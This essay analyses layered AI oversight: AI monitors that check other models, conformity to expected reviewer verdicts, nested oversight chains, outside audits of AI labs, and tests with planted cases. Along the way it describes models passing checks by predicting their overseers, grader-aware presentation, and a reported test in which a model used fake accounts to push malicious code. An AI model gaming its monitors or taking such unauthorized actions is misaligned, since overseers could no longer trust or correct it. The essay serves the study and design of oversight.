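Some findings about people seem to apply to AI as well. Auditors changed the evidence they listed more than they changed their ratings, and suppressing grader awareness in Claude changed the presentation more than the solution. In both cases, the part the reviewer reads was the easiest to change. The Norwegian judges tended to learn too much from one reversal, and AI monitors may do something similar, since a company that retrains a monitor on reversals teaches it to agree with the reviewer even where the reviewer was wrong.

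Timing carries over less well. Delaying a forecast may help an auditor, but it can't help a monitor whose training already contains the forecast.

The effect of rare review is also uncertain, because a monitor may keep the habits it learned when a grader scored every answer, even when nobody checks its work. Anthropic found little grader awareness in records of internal use, and some of the presentation habits became rarer when researchers made the training prompts look more like real use. These habits may therefore partly fade outside training, but nobody has shown this for a monitor's verdicts.

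Judges also differ in how much they mind being reversed. As forecasts improve, those who mind most would conform first, while others would keep ruling on their own evidence. If a company runs thousands of copies of one monitor, the copies don't differ in this way, so a forecast good enough to make one conform on a certain kind of file will probably make all of them conform.

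## Ways of arranging two layers of AI oversight

A company that runs thousands of copies of one monitor can't count on some copies being less averse than others to having their verdicts reversed, but it can decide who sees each verdict and when.

### AI systems that check AI systems

One common arrangement has a weaker system read everything and a stronger one read only what the first flags. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts of the models' work for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious.

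Claude's likely conclusions can't influence that first scan, which looks for the same patterns regardless. But Claude never saw the other 98% of the transcripts, so it couldn't correct anything the scan missed. An earlier, smaller search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, did miss some. Anthropic noticed them, including the fourth incident, only while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

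*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes using a verdict forecast to make some of the decisions. When an AI agent wants to do something that its rules don't settle, a responsible person decides, and a learning system trains on those decisions. The system can then refuse or restrict an action without waiting for the person if it predicts that they would do the same, but only the person can approve an action. If the person consistently approves some kind of action, the system can propose a rule that allows it from then on, which the person has to approve once.

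When approvals stay with a human, a bad forecast does limited damage because it mostly blocks harmless work. The new rules are riskier because someone who approved dangerous commands as readily as the testers in Anthropic's coding study might well agree to a rule that allows such commands, and no human would then see them.

Some plans for overseeing very capable models also involve predicting verdicts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one such plan, recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and successively stronger reward models help train stronger systems. Each layer of oversight then starts out as a predictor of someone's verdicts.

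### Trusting one model to check the next

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studies *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Each step is a game between the overseer and the model it oversees, such as a contest over backdoors in computer code. Both sides get Elo ratings, like chess players. In the standard Elo formula, an overseer rated *d* points above its opponent wins with probability

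1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last model in the chain is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, and that the overseer's side of the game is easier by 400 points at every step:

| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Extra steps help at first because each gap is smaller, but every step adds another chance of failure. Engels derives the best number of steps under various conditions.

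Models that can predict their overseers' verdicts could undermine this kind of chain. Such a model may pass its check by giving the answers it expects its overseer to accept, and then become the trusted overseer of a stronger model. Passing is weaker evidence that a model deserves that trust when the model is better at predicting verdicts.

### Outsiders who review a company's safety work

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) calls for layers of human oversight. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), an internal team should check each company's safety controls, and an outside auditor should assess whether they work. An independent board committee then receives reports from both, and from the staff who run the controls.

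According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six companies have agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January. These commitments are voluntary. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a committee could meet having seen only the internal team's verdict.

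METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms of outside review can vary. Anthropic is the overseer because it judges its own models first. METR is the reviewer, but it can only disagree publicly, not overturn the company's decisions.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests itself. METR drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, then approved the final text. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) worked only from Anthropic's report, so they read the company's arguments and conclusion before reaching their own. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and their conclusions didn't change during the company's checks.

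Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums this up as METR questioning the method while affirming that risk was low. Recording only the two verdicts would hide this disagreement about the reasons, which matters because capabilities are rising.

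If Anthropic can veto METR's report, their roles partly reverse. METR's draft becomes a first judgment that Anthropic can overturn, so METR has a reason to predict how Anthropic will react. Nothing suggests that this changed the October review, but the newer terms are better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team will have employee-like access, and that Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the team's reports but can't veto them.

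Redactions create a different problem, because readers can learn that a reviewer partly disagreed with a company without being able to fully check who was right. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

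Anthropic has been through several METR reviews, so it can probably predict many of METR's objections. It might respond by gathering better evidence, or only by writing a report that METR will find harder to criticize. Publishing successive versions helps outsiders see what changed. When Anthropic revised its February 2026 report after METR's review, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original (METR, 2026). METR had done the same with two versions of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

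OpenAI's programme divides the work among Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own oversight. It is allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

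These outsiders will see much of OpenAI's own assessment before they reach a verdict. They work within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge of employee-level access, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the investigations.

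Two organizations can also assess the same evidence separately. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer into approving malicious code. The institute released its own report alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both reports found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. A single joint report might have hidden that disagreement, which gives researchers a question to investigate next.

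### When the overseer sees the forecast

The two-outcome model gives a rough comparison of where to put a verdict forecast. In this table, the monitor is right 80% of the time and the engineer 70%, with independent mistakes. The forecast is perfect, and the monitor follows any forecast it sees before deciding:

| Arrangement | Monitor right | Both wrong | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
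| Forecast before the decision | 70% | 30% | Hidden mistakes | Experiments on auditors |
| Decision first, forecast after | 80% | 6% | Recording a first verdict | Related tests with AI advice |
| Forecast hidden, used to choose cases | 80% | 6% | Settling the disagreements | Inference |
| Reviewer drawn later from three | 78% | 15% | Keeping three reviewers available | Inference |

The second row holds only if the monitor's first verdict counts. If the monitor can freely change its verdict after seeing the forecast, it may give the same final verdict as if it had seen the forecast first. The company should therefore save the first verdict, use it to judge the monitor's accuracy, and require a reason for any change.

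In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, and varied whether they recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's. Radiologists who did so were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over the task. But they found the advice less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

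In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several ways of showing AI advice to 199 people. Some designs made people think before relying on the advice, for instance by asking them to make their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

In both experiments, people received advice about the right answer from a system that couldn't overrule them. The results support the idea that committing early protects a person's own reading, as Wilks's results with auditors also suggest. They don't show that this protection would withstand a strong fear of reversal. Fogliato's result also shows that people who commit first can hold on to their mistakes, so making the overseer commit first may reduce accuracy if the reviewer is the better judge.

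A company can hide the forecast and use it to choose cases for review, but whether this helps depends on who does the reviewing. In the two-outcome model, the monitor's verdict differs from the forecast on 380 of 1,000 uploads. If those go to the engineer and the forecast is perfect, the company already knows that the engineer will overturn the monitor every time. This turns 240 right verdicts into wrong ones and corrects only 140. The disagreements should go to someone else, or back to the engineer with more time and better evidence.

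A third person who always judges correctly but has time to check only 100 uploads would correct about 37 of the monitor's mistakes by checking disagreements, compared with 20 by checking uploads at random.

Choosing cases this way can also bring back the pressure to conform. Suppose the engineer does the 100 reviews, and the monitor can predict the engineer's verdict without the tool. If the company picks the uploads at random, the monitor conforms only if it gives avoiding a reversal more than 2.6 times as much weight as being right. If all 100 reviews come from the 380 disagreements, a dissenting verdict has a 26% chance of review, and the monitor conforms if it gives avoiding a reversal any more weight than being right. A reviewer who establishes the truth removes this pressure, because predicting the engineer's verdict no longer helps the monitor.

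### What the reviewer sees

Blind review has been tested directly in breast screening, where many programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity*, studied about 87,000 mammograms from a Dutch programme that alternated monthly between showing the second radiologist the first one's decision and hiding it. With blind reading, the programme caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% without it, but it also called back more women for further tests (3.3% compared with 2.8%).

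The programme called back every woman the two radiologists disagreed about, which helps explain both results. A company that blocks an upload whenever either layer objects would probably also miss fewer leaks and raise more false alarms.

In the two-outcome model, suppose an engineer who sees the monitor's verdict copies it half the time. Both are then wrong on the same 13% of uploads, and they disagree on 19%. Blind review cuts the shared mistakes to 6% but doubles the disagreements to 38%, which somebody has to settle. The engineer also loses the monitor's help in finding a suspicious line in a long file. The monitor could pass on the line without its verdict, although auditors who listed evidence for a known manager show that a list can reveal a verdict too.

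Blind review doesn't stop the monitor from predicting the engineer's verdict, so it works best combined with an arrangement that keeps this prediction from influencing the monitor's judgment.

Using several reviewers can help there. Suppose three engineers are each right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, and the company picks which one will review a file only after the monitor has ruled. Even a monitor that can predict all three verdicts can't predict which engineer will be chosen. Its safest choice is the majority view, which still differs from the chosen engineer's verdict on 21% of files. The majority is right 78% of the time, and following it barely lowers the monitor's accuracy.

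The monitor would conform in this case even if it gave less weight to avoiding reversal, because the majority is nearly as accurate as its own reading. But conforming does much less harm. Only one engineer reads each file, so the amount of reviewing hardly rises. The benefit shrinks if the engineers make the same mistakes as each other, as AI reviewers often do.

Some risk reports already use different kinds of reviewers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with one review by company staff and one by METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment. Claude can look for gaps in the argument cheaply, but it may miss the same problems as the models that the report covers. OpenAI's four assessors mostly investigate different questions, so they add breadth more than extra opinions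 on the same point.

### Audits at random and on schedule

The usual advice is to audit at random, so that an overseer has to be careful with every decision. This is good advice if the auditor finds out the truth, but if the auditor only gives another fallible opinion, random audits can pressure the overseer to match that opinion on every decision.

Suppose a monitor predicts the engineer perfectly and gives avoiding a reversal five times as much weight as being right, and the engineer audits 10% of uploads. If the monitor can tell which uploads will be audited, it conforms on those and follows its own evidence on the other 90%. If the audits are random, the expected penalty is large enough to make it conform on everything. Random audits are better for a monitor that gives avoiding a reversal and being right equal weight, because it never conforms under them. These conclusions are inferred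 from the model and leave out effort, which a monitor might stop making where it knows that nobody will check.

Testing a model only just before release makes the audit predictable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss dangers that arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally, and can't assess the procedures and controls around the model. Evaluators who work inside the company for months can look at more stages, and the company has less chance to prepare for one known date.

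However, random audits are poor at finding rare events. If each of Anthropic's four incidents appeared in just one of the 481 million transcripts, a random check of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Random checks work for common mistakes, such as an engineer's habit of approving a certain kind of file, but a company needs a targeted search or planted cases for rare ones.

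### Paying for the truth and recording dissent

Rewarding an overseer for the right answer avoids the problem that Prendergast described, but someone has to find out what the right answer was. A company may discover a leak when an outsider uses a stolen password, but it rarely learns that a file the monitor blocked was harmless. If the company penalized the monitor only for mistakes that later came to light, the monitor would do best to block everything. The company therefore needs to check a random sample of both passed and blocked files.

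The files checked for truth also have to outweigh the rest in the monitor's reward. In the earlier training example with a perfectly predictable engineer, the monitor could still get more reward by copying the engineer even when half of the files were checked. A company that can't check many files could give the checked ones more weight, or stop rewarding agreement on the rest. Careful checks take more time than ordinary reviews, but their results stay useful for testing later monitors.

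Many important questions have no answer that anyone can check soon. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that others could clearly prove or disprove. Nobody can wait for a catastrophe to test a claim that the risk is low, so outsiders have to judge the evidence for it, which makes redactions more harmful.

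An overseer can also follow the verdict it expects from its reviewer while recording that it disagrees. For example, a monitor might pass a file because company policy requires it, but note that the file probably contains real passwords. A third person could then check the notes. The monitor's decisions would be no more accurate until someone did, but errors it shares with its reviewer would be easier to find.

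Recording the monitor's dissent in a note works only if the note can't count against the monitor. If its trainers later reward it for notes that engineers like, the notes will conform too. A monitor that is never penalized for its notes might instead add a doubt to every file, so the company should check some notes for accuracy. Recorded dissent also fails if the monitor's prediction of how reviewers will judge it has already changed how it reads the file. The case for recorded dissent is inferred from the auditor experiments, where judgments and listed evidence didn't always change together.

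### Withholding the forecast at random

A company that already shows its monitor a forecast can measure the effect by hiding the forecast for a randomly chosen 5% of uploads. The tool still makes a forecast for those uploads, so the company can compare verdicts between files where the monitor saw the forecast and files of the same type, with the same forecast, where it didn't. Because the hidden group was chosen at random, any large difference must come from showing the forecast.

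AI monitors allow an even closer match, because two fresh copies can judge the same file. Suppose the forecast for 1,000 files is "pass". The copy that doesn't see the forecast flags 100 of them, and the copy that sees it flags 20. Their flags overlap on 18 files, so they disagree on 84, 82 of which only the first copy flagged. Someone should then check those 84 files. If most of the 82 are leaks, the forecast is suppressing good judgments, but if most are harmless, it is correcting false alarms.

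The comparison shows how much the monitor responds to the forecast, but it doesn't show whether the monitor is relying on the engineer's judgment or avoiding having its decisions reversed.

Training the forecaster only on the withheld cases also solves much of the feedback problem in retraining. The company must choose these files at random from both passes and flags, and the engineer must judge them without seeing the forecast or the monitor's verdict. Suppose the company processes 100,000 uploads, withholds the forecast on 5,000, and has the engineer read 500 of those. In the feedback loop where a reviewer followed the forecast 90% of the time, the 500 verdicts would usually bring the estimate within four points of the reviewer's own flag rate in one round, while ordinary retraining took about 20.

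Five hundred verdicts may be too few to train a detailed forecaster, especially for unusual files. Verdicts from before anyone used the tool can help until they go out of date.

Withholding a useful forecast also lowers accuracy. If the monitor alone is right 70% of the time and would be right 90% of the time by following a better engineer, hiding the forecast on 5% of files lowers overall accuracy by one percentage point. That seems a small loss in exchange for learning how the forecast affects the monitor.

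The method depends on the monitor not being influenced by forecasts that are withheld from it. A monitor that has seen thousands of forecasts may have learned to predict the next one, and would then behave similarly whether or not the company shows it. The company can guard against this by also comparing the verdicts of a copy of the monitor that has never trained on forecasts or worked with them.

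### A test with planted cases

Random withholding uses whatever files happen to arrive, and few of them may reveal a serious problem. A company can test for collapse directly by planting files on which it knows the engineer is wrong. Anthropic's coding study already planted a dangerous command to test people. The same idea can test whether a monitor copies their mistakes:

1. Staff create files with realistic but worthless passwords, along with harmless files that look similar. The truth is then certain, and nobody suffers if a planted file gets through.
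2. Engineers judge the files without seeing a forecast or the monitor's verdict. The company keeps the leaks that they repeatedly pass, and matches them with harmless files that they also pass.
3. The company checks that the forecast for both groups is "pass", at about the same probability, and that the monitor can usually tell the groups apart on its own.
4. It mixes the files into ordinary work and randomly decides whether the monitor sees the forecast.
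5. It repeats the test with two copies of the monitor, only one of which trained with a penalty for reversals.

The repeated readings in step 2 matter because people also make careless mistakes. An engineer who wrongly passes 30% of leaks at random would pass 9% of them twice in a row. A third reading would cut that to about 3%, leaving mostly files that the engineer consistently misjudges.

The number to watch is the gap between the flag rates on planted leaks and on the matched harmless files. The forecast is the same for both, so only the monitor's own evidence can produce a gap. With 200 files in each group, the results might look like this:

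| | Leaks flagged | Harmless files flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Forecast shown, monitor still independent | 70% | 12% | 58 points |
| Forecast shown, judgment has collapsed | 4% | 3% | 1 point |

In the middle row, the forecast made the monitor more reluctant to flag anything, but the monitor still told the files apart almost as well as before. In the last row, the monitor's own evidence no longer affected its verdict. Before running the test, the company should decide how small a gap counts as a collapse, for example anything under 10 points. With 200 files per group, the margin of error on that 1-point gap would be about four points.

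If the gap collapses only in the copy that trained with a reversal penalty, the cause is anticipatory conformity. If it collapses in both copies, the monitor probably relies too much on the engineer or learned the engineer's mistakes earlier. Telling a single monitor that nobody will review its work is a weaker test, because some models treat this as a sign that researchers are testing them.

The company should also ask the monitor a factual question in a separate session, such as whether the file contains working passwords. The answer shows whether the forecast changed only the monitor's verdict or also its reading of the file.

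A bad result wouldn't by itself prove that the company should remove the forecast. The engineer gets every planted leak wrong, so an honest monitor that rightly defers to a better engineer would miss many of them. The company also needs ordinary files with known answers to see whether following the forecast helps overall. But if the company relies on the monitor to catch the engineer's mistakes, the monitor has to succeed on the planted leaks.

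### What independence costs

Independent overseers are less consistent. One copy of a monitor might block a file that another copy passes, and staff who see both decisions will reasonably complain. The company can reduce this inconsistency by publishing rules, such as a ban on passwords outside the internal network, without giving monitors a forecast for each case. Everyone then knows what to expect, and reviewers can check from the facts whether a file breaks a rule. Under *qingshi*, by contrast, consistency comes from private advice, which leaves no real appeal.

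Reversals will also become more common. Each one takes time to explain, and a manager may see the increase as a failure. If the company can't tolerate more reversals, running one layer of oversight and saving the cost of the other would be more honest than keeping a second layer that always agrees. A company that wants both layers should judge the monitor by its accuracy on checked cases and expect some disagreement.

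Extra steps can slow urgent decisions. Giving provisional answers took the veterinary radiologists no measurable extra time, but blind reviews and discussing disagreements will often take longer. A monitor can block a risky upload while people decide, but this doesn't help when delay is dangerous, as with a repair to a failing hospital system. Companies could use full blind review for serious or irreversible actions and for a random sample of the rest.

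The hardest objection to removing the tool is that overseers will predict the verdicts anyway, as monitors trained on past reviews can. A company can measure this by asking a copy of its monitor, in a separate session and without the tool, to predict the engineer's verdicts. If the copy is right 95% of the time, removing the tool will achieve little. The monitor may not use such predictions when it decides, so the planted cases are still worth running. If they show a collapse, the company will have to change the monitor's training or its reviewers.
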